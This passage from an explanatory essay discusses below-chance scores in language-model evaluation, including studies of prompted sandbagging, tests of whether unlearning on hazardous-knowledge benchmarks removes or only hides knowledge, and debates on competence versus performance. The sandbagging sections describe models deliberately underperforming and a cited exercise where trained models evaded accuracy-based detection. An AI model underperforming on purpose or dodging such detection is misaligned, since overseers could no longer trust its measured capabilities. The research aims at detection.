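This is highest when a is zero. The table shows the result for a respondent who is always wrong, along with the information in each answer, in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The calculation assumes errors are spread evenly over the distractors.

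| Options | Score after switching | Bits from an always-wrong answer | Bits from an always-right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 33% | 0.42 | 2 |
| 10 | 11% | 0.15 | 3.32 |

On ten options, answers that are always wrong carry less than a twentieth of the information in answers that are always right.

A below-chance score requires much less knowledge when questions have many options than when they have two. A student who can't solve a physics problem may still notice that one of the ten options has the wrong units. The student would score zero by choosing such an option every time, but only about 11% by ruling it out and guessing among the other nine. A score of zero on ten-option questions is therefore compatible with knowing almost nothing about the right answers. With two options, ruling out the wrong answer is the same as knowing the right one, which is why clinical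 tests usually have only two.

### Telling small models to underperform

In a preregistered pilot published in April 2026, Cacioli tested whether the clinical method could detect sandbagging. The pilot used three small models (Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini) and ten-option MMLU-Pro questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each model answered 500 questions per subject under each of four sets of instructions, for 24,000 trials in total. The first set asked for honest answers. The second told the model to "deliberately underperform" and to act like a much weaker model. The third warned of close scrutiny. The fourth used several prompts, each on about a third of the questions, including one that told the model to choose the option it thought least likely to be correct.

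The last column of the table is calculated from the honest scores using the formula above, not measured in the pilot. It shows the score expected if a model excluded its honest choice and picked at random among the other nine options.

| Model and subject | Honest | Told to underperform | Told to pick the least likely | Honest choice set aside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, physics | 33.8% | 26.8% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
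| Qwen, law | 30.0% | 30.6% | 12.0% | 7.8% |
| Qwen, psychology | 63.2% | 61.6% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| Qwen, economics | 54.6% | 54.8% | 2.4% | 5.0% |
| Llama, physics | 27.4% | 16.6% | 10.8% | 8.1% |
| Llama, law | 26.4% | 15.6% | 15.1% | 8.2% |
| Llama, psychology | 57.6% | 41.8% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Llama, economics | 49.2% | 30.0% | 24.7% | 5.6% |
| Phi, physics | 25.7% | 22.4% | 5.4% | 8.3% |
| Phi, law | 27.4% | 23.8% | 8.4% | 8.1% |
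| Phi, psychology | 62.6% | 60.4% | 3.0% | 4.2% |
| Phi, economics | 52.2% | 51.2% | 3.0% | 5.3% |

None of the 12 combinations of model and subject fell below the 10% chance level when the models were asked to underperform, so the pilot failed its registered test. The instruction had little effect on Qwen and Phi, which gave the same answers as before to between 61% and 89% of the questions, depending on the subject. Llama changed more of its answers, but it did so by shifting toward certain letters, choosing E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1% of the time. Its accuracy on physics questions whose correct answer was E rose by 32.7 points under the instruction.

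The instruction may have made below-chance scores unlikely. A much weaker model would score close to 10%, so a model that followed the instruction perfectly would do the same. Cacioli acknowledges that the instruction was vague and that a model could satisfy it just by adding noise.

Asking for the least likely answer had a much larger effect on two of the models. Qwen's score fell to 2.4% in economics, and Phi's fell to 3.0% in psychology and economics. Cacioli writes that the low scores would remain significant after a correction for multiple tests, but this seems true of only four of them. With about 167 questions per combination, a score has to be 3.0% or lower to meet the pilot's threshold. The 5.4% scores are too high, and Qwen's 12.0% in law is above chance.

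Cacioli concludes that Qwen and Phi can avoid right answers but don't do so when told to underperform. The scores show that these models can use what they know to choose wrong options. But on average the scores are only slightly lower than those in the last column, so they reveal little knowledge that the honest scores hadn't already shown. Also, a model that picks the least likely option when asked is following its instructions, not concealing anything.

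Llama did not score below chance in any subject, even when asked for the least likely answer. It still got 34.3% of the psychology questions right, perhaps because it had trouble reversing its usual task.

### Rotating the options

The pilot always presented the options in the original order, so Llama might have chosen E and F because of the content listed there. In *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging*, Cacioli (2026) repeated the test with the same models and 2,000 questions, and also rotated each question's options by a random number of places.

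Llama kept favoring the same letter after the answer options were rotated. When told to underperform, it chose E 51.2% of the time in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. With rotated options, it was right on 72.1% of the questions whose correct answer was E and 4.3% of those whose correct answer was A. A researcher who looked only at the questions whose correct answer was A would see a below-chance score and might conclude that the model was avoiding the right answers.

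Llama was still more likely to choose E when E was correct. The rotation put the correct answer under E on about a tenth of the questions. Llama chose E on 72.1% of those questions and on 49.9% of all questions, so it must have chosen E on about 47% of the questions where E was wrong. Its preference for E was strong, but it was still using its knowledge to answer correctly.

The preference was less consistent on individual questions. Llama gave the same letter before and after the rotation on 37.3% of them, below the 50% threshold that Cacioli had registered for confirming a fixed position habit. It chose the same content under its new letter on 19.7%. The strength of the preference also seems to depend on details of the test. Llama chose E much more often than in the pilot, although both studies used the same questions and always took the model's most probable answer.

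Cacioli proposes treating an uneven spread of answer letters as a warning sign of sandbagging. This would have flagged Llama, but other kinds of pressure might produce the same change in an honest model, and the rate of false alarms is unknown. A model that chose wrong answers by their content could also avoid the warning.

Both studies also tested only models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, which answered without reasoning. Larger models might be better at identifying the right answer and choosing another, and at avoiding suspiciously low scores by mixing right and wrong answers, as some people do. Cacioli cites a 2025 exercise by Taylor and colleagues in which one team trained models to underperform and another tried to detect them. The models imitated the scores of weaker models well enough to defeat accuracy-based detection methods.

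### Below-chance scores after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. A common test is WMDP, a set of four-option questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. If the training removed the knowledge and the model has no other reason to favor particular answers, it should score about 25%.

Researchers don't always treat the chance level of 25% as the target for unlearning. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* (2024) counts a score close to 25% as success. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) gives the same chance level but adds that "lower accuracy implies more successful forgetting". *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) also treats lower accuracy as stronger unlearning, without setting a minimum. By that standard, a model that scored 5% would have forgotten more than one that scored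 25%. But under the reasoning behind symptom validity tests, a score of 5% would suggest that the model still had some of the knowledge, because a model that had lost it could not avoid the right answers so consistently.

But a score of 5% wouldn't prove that the knowledge remained either. *Leak@k* (2025) added a fifth option, "Sorry, I don't know the answer", to WMDP's biology questions. The original model chose it 12.4% of the time. After unlearning with NPO, a method that trains a model away from unwanted answers, the model chose it 94.2% of the time. If the unlearned model chose its other answers without regard to content, it would score about 1.5%, compared with 20% for guessing evenly among all five options. The fifth option is never correct, so the test is no longer balanced, and a fixed preference for refusing can produce a very low score.

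Unlearning can also create lures, because some methods train a model on false answers to replace the true ones. *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation* (2025) includes such answers among the options in its multiple-choice test, on the expectation that a model trained this way will give them a higher probability than answers it has never seen. A model that chooses them could score below chance whether or not it still knows the true answers.

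The right comparison may not be 25% in any case. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026) had people check 128 of WMDP's cybersecurity questions and found that 20 of them didn't test dangerous knowledge. A model that guessed on the other 108 and kept its original accuracy of 58% on those 20 would score:

(0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128 ≈ 30%

A score of 25% would then be five points below the score expected after removing only the dangerous knowledge. *SHRED* (2026) points out that many WMDP questions depend on knowledge from outside the texts researchers use for unlearning, so removing what those texts taught won't necessarily lower the score to 25%.

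A score at chance can also hide information, because avoiding the right answer on some questions may cancel out choosing it on others. *Large Language Model Unlearning via Embedding-Corrupted Prompts* therefore trained a simple classifier to predict the right answer from the scores the model gave the four options. If the unlearning worked, the classifier should also be right only 25% of the time. This test is more general than reversing the answers, since the classifier can learn whatever rule best recovers the right ones.

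### Comparison with a model that never learned

The most direct check is to compare an unlearned model with one that never had the knowledge. In *Compared to What?*, Kaleem (2026) taught two small models the birthplaces of invented people, each chosen from a list of 12 cities. Some models then went through unlearning for 48 of these people. Others learned the same material without those 48 facts. In a third group, Kaleem froze the lower layers during unlearning, which kept the facts encoded there and made these models known cases of suppression.

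Accuracy barely distinguished the suppressed models from the never-taught ones. A randomly chosen forgotten person's result from a suppressed model would rank above one from a never-taught model between 52% and 55% of the time, counting ties as half. These results don't rule out that suppression can lead to below-chance accuracy, because Kaleem kept each model from the first checkpoint at which its accuracy was 15% or lower and its other abilities were mostly intact. Chance was 8.3%, so this rule favoured models whose accuracy hadn't yet fallen to chance.

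In the larger model, Qwen3-0.6B, unlearning with NPO left the natural logarithm of the correct city's probability between 23 and 46 units below the never-taught level. With RMU, which pushes the model's internal activity on the unwanted material in a random direction, the gap was 8 units, which still means a probability about 3,000 times smaller. Kaleem argues that nothing would make the correct city so unlikely in a model that had never learned the fact. Yang and Yeung (2026), whom Kaleem cites, found a smaller gap of about 2.8 units in a different experiment.

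Part of the drop came from general damage, since NPO also lowered the probability of the assigned city by 10 to 17 units for invented people whom no model had learned about. But the additional drop for the forgotten people was clear in every unlearned model. The comparison is between models and groups of people, not between the correct city and the 11 wrong ones, so this additional drop could have two causes. Training might have lowered the probability of the correct city in particular, which would preserve information about the key, or it might have made all 12 cities unlikely whenever a forgotten person's name appeared, which would not preserve that information.

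Other tests for remaining knowledge can give conflicting results. Kaleem trained simple classifiers to read the birthplaces from Qwen3-0.6B's internal activity. The classifiers did about as well on models unlearned with NPO or RMU as on a model that was never taught the birthplaces. But when Kaleem retrained the unlearned models on half of the forgotten facts, their accuracy on the other half rose by more than retraining on never-taught facts would explain.

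*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) tests another method, which estimates whether a model recognises an answer that it doesn't give. In a model trained to sandbag on MMLU, the recognition score was 0.85 for answers it concealed and 0.30 for questions it didn't know. After RMU unlearning, the score for Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.85 to 0.39, close to the 0.35 for unknown questions. The method can detect concealed knowledge in a model that scores at chance, where a below-chance test would find nothing. Its result after unlearning is harder to interpret because Kaleem's retraining experiment suggests that traces of a fact can survive when a model's internal activity no longer reveals it.

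## From a below-chance score to a cognitive deficit

A below-chance score can also lead researchers to the opposite conclusion. Instead of suspecting that a model knows more than it shows, they may conclude that it has a cognitive deficit, meaning that it lacks an ability. The "compositional deficit" that FlipSet is supposed to reveal is one example. That conclusion is the strongest of three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

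- **The model chose a certain wrong option.** On a sound test with enough independent items, counting the answers establishes this.
- **The model followed a certain rule**, such as naming the string the camera shows. This needs items on which the suspected rule and its rivals predict different answers.
- **The model lacks an ability.** This needs evidence that the model would still fail if nothing else about the test got in its way.

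It is hard to infer from a below-chance score that a model lacks an ability, because a model can have an ability (competence) without showing it on a particular test (performance). The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced this distinction. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, describes a native English speaker who accidentally says "I swimmed yesterday". This person knows the past tense of "swim", whereas an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge to do so.

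*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. This definition doesn't require a model to "know" anything. People can accept it and still disagree about which conditions are ideal.

### Children and false beliefs

Psychologists have argued about this problem for decades because young children score below chance on false-belief tasks. In the classic version, a boy called Maxi puts his chocolate in a cupboard and leaves the room, and his mother moves it to a drawer. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate. The correct answer is the cupboard, and the lure is the drawer, where the child knows the chocolate is.

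*Meta-Analysis of Theory-of-Mind Development* (Wellman, Cross and Watson, 2001) combined 178 studies of such tasks. At 30 months, children were wrong more than 80% of the time. They scored significantly below chance up to 41 months, reached 50% correct at about 44 months and scored significantly above chance from 48 months. In the better-controlled studies, children correctly answered 98% of the control questions, such as where the chocolate was now, so confusion about the story can't explain the errors.

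The young children therefore seemed to follow a rule of naming the real location. Psychologists disagree about why. The children may not understand that a belief can be false, or they may understand this but be unable to set aside what they know.

Wellman and colleagues tried to settle this by looking at studies that weakened the lure. In some, the chocolate was gone by the time of the question, so there was no real location to name. At 44 months, this would raise a score from 50% to 68%. The youngest children improved too, but only from below chance to about chance. Presenting the move as a trick on Maxi also helped, as did stating his belief outright. Even with the most helpful conditions combined, a statistical model put children significantly above chance only from 40 months.

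Wellman and colleagues argue that children who had the concept would score above chance once the lure was gone. The mixture formula for lures implies the same, because a child whose expected score is 50% on two-option questions with no lure knows none of the answers. A group could also average 50% if half the children always passed and half always failed. But groups that scored near chance tended to answer repeated questions less consistently, which suggests many of the children were guessing.

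Scholl and Leslie (2001), in *Minds, Modules, and Meta‐Analysis*, replied that the results are equally compatible with an early grasp of belief. They rejected the assumption that an easier task should help younger children more than older ones. Leslie, German and Polizzi (2005) proposed that people assume by default that others' beliefs are true, and that young children are still poor at suppressing this assumption. This account could also explain the chance scores. A child who assumed that Maxi's belief was true would suppose that Maxi knew the chocolate was gone. Neither location would fit that belief, so the child might guess.

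Later studies found more success among young children. *Processing Demands Impact 3-Year-Olds' Performance in a Spontaneous-Response Task* describes an experiment by Setoh and colleagues with children aged two and a half. In the story, a girl's brother takes her apple away while she is out. After practising answering "where" questions by pointing at pictures, the children scored reliably above chance when asked where the girl would look. Ghrear, Baimel and colleagues (2021), in *Are the classic false belief tasks cursed?*, tested 230 children aged three to six and found that the younger ones passed as often as the older ones when they didn't have to set aside their own knowledge.

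An easier task may reveal an ability, but it may also let children pass without that ability. Wellman and colleagues describe a version in which Cookie Monster says he thinks his cookie is in the red box, and the child must then say where Cookie Monster thinks it is. The child can pass by repeating his words. In Setoh's story, only one of the two containers had ever held the apple, so a child could pass by pointing to the container associated with it.

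Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006), in *Reading Minds versus Following Rules*, report that children who fail false-belief tasks also fail control tasks that make similar demands but don't involve mental states. This suggests that the difficulty isn't specific to beliefs, but it doesn't prove that the children understand beliefs. The psychologist Josef Perner, whose account Wellman and colleagues discuss, argues that young children don't yet understand representations of any kind, including photographs. On that view, they would fail both types of task because of something broader than a deficit in understanding beliefs.

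### Language models as judges of grammar

A similar question came up in a dispute about older language models. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked two versions of GPT-3 (davinci2 and davinci3) and an early ChatGPT whether each of 80 sentences was grammatically correct. The sentences covered eight grammatical topics, and half were grammatical. Each model judged every sentence ten times.

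The models were right 57.2% of the time overall and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time. Because half the sentences were grammatical, each model's accuracy on grammatical and on ungrammatical sentences can be calculated from its total score and its rate of "yes" answers. The last three columns of the table come from that calculation.

| Model | Total score | "Yes" answers | Grammatical sentences right | Ungrammatical sentences right | d′ |
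|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci2 | 59.0% | 60.0% | 69% | 49% | 0.47 |
| davinci3 | 55.6% | 89.1% | 95% | 17% | 0.64 |
| ChatGPT | 57.0% | 75.0% | 82% | 32% | 0.45 |

Davinci3 and ChatGPT scored well below 50% on ungrammatical sentences, but d′ was positive for all three models, so they weren't systematically mistaking bad grammar for good. The below-chance scores came from weak sensitivity combined with a bias toward answering "yes".

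Dentella and colleagues also tested 80 people, who scored well above chance on both kinds of sentence and gave more stable answers than the models. The researchers concluded that the models weren't sensitive to the grammatical violations and that the results challenged claims of human-like language ability.

In *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*, Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) objected that the task also required the models to understand the phrase "grammatically correct" and apply it. People can speak grammatically without being able to state the rules. Hu and colleagues therefore paired each sentence with one that differed only in the grammatical feature under test, and checked which sentence the model assigned a higher probability. A preference for "yes" can't affect this comparison because the model doesn't answer a question.

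On these pairs, the models scored at or near 100% on every topic except centre embedding, which places clauses inside other clauses. People had also found that topic hard, and only 47.1% of their judgements were correct. Hu and colleagues describe this as below chance, but the figure comes from ten people judging the same ten sentences repeatedly, which is too little data to distinguish it from 50%.

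They also gave four models the same instructions as the human participants, which asked for "C" if a sentence was correct and "N" if it was not. The preference for "yes" disappeared in every model except davinci2. Davinci2 and davinci3 still scored near chance, while the newer GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than people. The answer key may explain part of the human shortfall. For example, 43% of participants accepted sentences like "Gary still perhaps drives to work", which the key listed as ungrammatical.

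The original team replied that people can judge a sentence without comparing it with a partner, so the models should have to do the same. The probability cut-off that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences classified only 60% of them correctly for davinci2 and 58% for davinci3, about the same as when the models answered the question directly.

These results are compatible because a sentence's probability also depends on its length and on how rare its words are. Suppose a grammatical error makes a sentence 100 times less probable, but a rare word makes it 10,000 times less probable. The model will then give the grammatical sentence a higher probability in every matched pair, although no single cut-off can separate all the grammatical sentences from the ungrammatical ones. Its probabilities therefore reflect grammar without amounting to a judgement that a sentence is ungrammatical.

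The human task may also have involved more comparison than the reply suggests. Each person saw five good and five bad sentences on a single grammatical topic, repeated ten times in random order. People therefore had many chances to compare sentences of the same type, and their accuracy rose with repetition.

The original team had a stronger objection to the results for the newer models. The sentences were already online when Hu and colleagues ran their tests, so the models might have seen them in training. The team also objected that Hu and colleagues had excluded some strange replies or scored them leniently. When all of those replies were counted as wrong, people did better than davinci2 and davinci3, but the newer models still outperformed both davinci models. Dentella, Günther and Leivada maintain in a later paper, *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), that larger models still don't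 comprehend language as well as people do.

The evidence supports a narrower deficit than the one first proposed. Davinci2 and davinci3 were poor at judging single sentences when asked, and changing the instructions didn't fix this. But they scored nearly perfectly on most of the matched pairs, which is hard to reconcile with insensitivity to the violations.

### Verbs in nested sentences

Measuring probabilities doesn't remove every obstacle. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) measured them from the start in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* and still found below-chance scores. They tested four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, on sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The keys that the man holds are…" At each verb, they compared the probabilities of the singular and plural forms.

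The models almost always chose the right form of the inner verb, "holds". The researchers then added three words between "man" and its verb. The table shows the results when the new noun differed in number from the inner subject and matched the outer one.

| Sentence | Correct inner verb | Result for GPT-2 models |
|---|---|---|
| The keys that the man holds are… | holds | Near perfect |
| The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are… | holds | Below chance |
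| The key that the men near the cabinet hold is… | hold | Not below chance |

In the second sentence, the models usually preferred "hold". They may have matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", but that rule also gives the wrong answer in the third sentence, where the models didn't fall below chance. Lakretz and colleagues found that the models made more errors overall when the correct verb was singular. A preference for plural verbs, combined with interference from the other nouns, would fit both results better than the nearest-noun rule alone.

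Lakretz and colleagues concluded that these models have a shortcoming in processing recursive structure, structure that can contain copies of itself. Three points support this conclusion. The test used next-word prediction, which GPT-2 was trained to do, so the model didn't have to follow unfamiliar instructions. The models handled the shorter sentences, so they could deal with the vocabulary and the basic format. People in an earlier Italian study also found the inner verb harder, but they stayed above chance.

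However, the models were above chance on the outer verb in the same long sentences, even though it was further from its subject. They therefore had difficulty only with the inner verb, not with every long-distance relation.

Andrew Lampinen replied in 2023 that the comparison with people was unfair. According to Millière and Rathkopf, he pointed out that the human participants had received substantial instructions, training and feedback, while the models had seen only the test sentences. When he put a few examples in the prompt, language models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) adds that, in Lampinen's analysis, people seemed to perform near chance the first few times they saw difficult structures, even after training.

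### Whether help reveals an ability or teaches it

One objection is that Lampinen's examples may have taught the models how to do the task. A model can pick up a pattern from examples in a prompt, even though they don't permanently change it. If every example had the same form as "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds", for instance, a model could learn to match the inner verb to the second noun and answer correctly without working out which clause was inside which.

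Success on different structures is harder to explain this way, so the results on deeper nesting are better evidence than success on sentences just like the examples. The amount of help also matters, because a few examples are unlikely to teach the grammar of nested clauses from nothing, whereas training on millions of new captions, as with CLIP and negation, could easily create a new ability.

The same objection applies to people, whose scores don't show what they could do before training if the training taught them the task. Lampinen's results therefore undermine the claimed contrast between people and models even if we can't tell whether the examples revealed an ability or taught one. But they don't show that GPT-2 could have handled the long sentences without help.

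### Fair comparisons and their limits

Firestone argues for "species-fair" comparisons, a term from animal research. Researchers can place human-like limits on machines, machine-like limits on people, or adapt the task to each. Such adjustments sometimes reveal an ability. For example, babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at objects that seem to float, which suggests that poor motor control was hiding some understanding.

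Adjustments can also confirm a deficit. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to speak, but this could be because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar, and his vocal tract could not easily explain that failure.

Millière and Rathkopf apply this reasoning to language models. They use the term auxiliary oversight for the mistake of assuming that a failure always shows a missing ability, and they describe three kinds of obstacle that can cause a competent model to fail:

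- **Auxiliary task demands** are requirements that aren't part of the ability under test. Asking a model which of two sentences is "better English" requires an explicit judgement as well as sensitivity to grammar.
- **Computational bottlenecks** limit how much processing a model can do before it answers. In one example, a model had to decide whether jars or glow sticks were "too big" in a sentence about making lamps. It preferred the wrong answer after a few internal steps and the right one after more.
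- **Mechanistic interference** occurs when one process disrupts another. Small models trained on a type of arithmetic can develop a general method but still make errors because of answers they memorised earlier.

A lure may work through mechanistic interference, in which a habit overrides a method that would have given the right answer. But this can't be inferred from the score alone, because a model with only the habit would make the same errors.

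It isn't always clear whether a demand is auxiliary. Webb and colleagues found that language models could match people on puzzles such as "if ABC becomes ABE, what does MNO become?" Lewis and Mitchell then scrambled the alphabet, and the models did worse. Webb's team replied that the new version required counting positions in the alphabet, which models do poorly without tools. Lewis and Mitchell could answer that someone who understood the analogy could apply it to a new alphabet. The dispute depends partly on whether counting is part of the ability the puzzles were meant to test.

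Without some limit, almost any failure could be blamed on an auxiliary demand. Millière and Rathkopf suggest asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that produce its successes or from other parts. This test is reasonable, but it requires evidence about the model's inner workings that a score can't provide. A critic who has only scores can still ask the model's defenders to name the auxiliary demand and predict what will happen when it is removed.

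*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly warns that passing one test doesn't establish an ability and that failing one doesn't prove its absence. It cites work by Kouwenhoven and colleagues on a false-belief test in which a model that can't answer in the required format may still give the right completion a higher probability. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) examines whether benchmarks measure what they are supposed to, which psychologists call construct validity. One requirement is that the items cover all the important aspects of the ability. FlipSet's 180-degree turns cover only a small part of taking another person's viewpoint. Another requirement is that scores agree with tests of similar abilities and not with tests of unrelated ones.

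### Checks before claiming a deficit

The following checks apply when the score is reliably below chance and the answer key is sound. The first checks change the items, and the later ones change the help given and the comparison group.

One way to test for a deficit is to replace the tempting wrong option with one that has no special appeal. If the score only rises to chance, that points to a deficit, as Wellman and colleagues argued about young children. A score well above chance suggests that the tempting option was hiding an ability, provided the new items can't be solved by a shortcut. GPT-4.1 did far better on DialToM when the wrong options came from unrelated conversations, but it may have chosen the right one just by matching the topic.

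**2. Reverse the cue.** Add items on which the suspected shortcut gives the right answer. As in the mixture formula, let a be the share of items the model knows and s the share on which it follows the cue. If these shares are the same in both sets of two-option items:

a = score when the cue helps + score when the cue misleads − 1

s = score when the cue helps − score when the cue misleads

Scores of 95% and 5% give an a of zero, which is no evidence of an ability beyond following the cue and so favours a deficit. Scores of 95% and 40% give an a of 35%, so the model seems to have some ability even though it scores below chance on the misleading items. On the optical illusions that Vo and colleagues used, the models had an a of about 2%, which is closer to the first case.

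**3. Testing the component skills, with a correction for guessing, can help locate the deficit.** If a model fails on a component, the deficit may lie in that skill and not in the broader ability. If it has the components but still fails the full task, it may have trouble combining them. Raw component scores can exaggerate this trouble because they include lucky guesses.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a two-option test of one skill and 70% on a four-option test of another. Corrected for guessing, both scores imply that the model applies the skill on 60% of the items. If the skills are independent, it applies both on 36% of the items. Multiplying the raw scores would give 56%. A model that follows a lure on the remaining items would then score 36% on the full task even if it had no difficulty combining the skills. The two skills must overlap on at least 20% of the items, so a score reliably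 below 20% would be stronger evidence of a deficit in combining them. Each component test also needs a balanced answer key, which FlipSet's question about whether the monkey sees a different string lacks.

**4. Response format.** Researchers can vary the format by asking for a choice between two options, a written answer or a rating, and by comparing probabilities where they are available. *Grammaticality Representation in ChatGPT as Compared to Linguists and Laypeople* (Qiu, Duan and Cai, 2024) similarly tested ChatGPT on 148 grammatical topics by having it rate sentences against a reference sentence, rate them on a seven-point scale and choose the better of two. Letting the model reason before it answers also tests for a computational bottleneck. Failure in every format is evidence for a deficit. Success in only some formats suggests a problem with performance, or a narrower deficit like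 davinci3's difficulty in judging single sentences.

**5. Giving examples.** This test starts with examples that show how to answer but don't contain the difficult structure. For nested sentences, these could be simple sentences with the correct verb. If they raise the score, the model probably had the ability but hadn't understood the task. If only examples with the difficult structure help, the model may have learned something new, so it needs testing on structures that the examples didn't include. A deficit is more likely if neither kind of example helps, or if the improvement doesn't carry over to new structures.

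**6. Human comparison.** People should get the same items, instructions, examples and practice as the model. If they fail too, the items may be faulty or unusually hard, and the model's score isn't evidence that it lacks an ability people have. If people pass and the model still fails after the other checks, the case for a deficit is much stronger.

People's actual scores matter because researchers may overestimate them. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the word "anthropofabulation" for judging other minds against an inflated idea of human competence. People scored 47.1% on centre embedding, so assuming a human score of 100% could be misleading.
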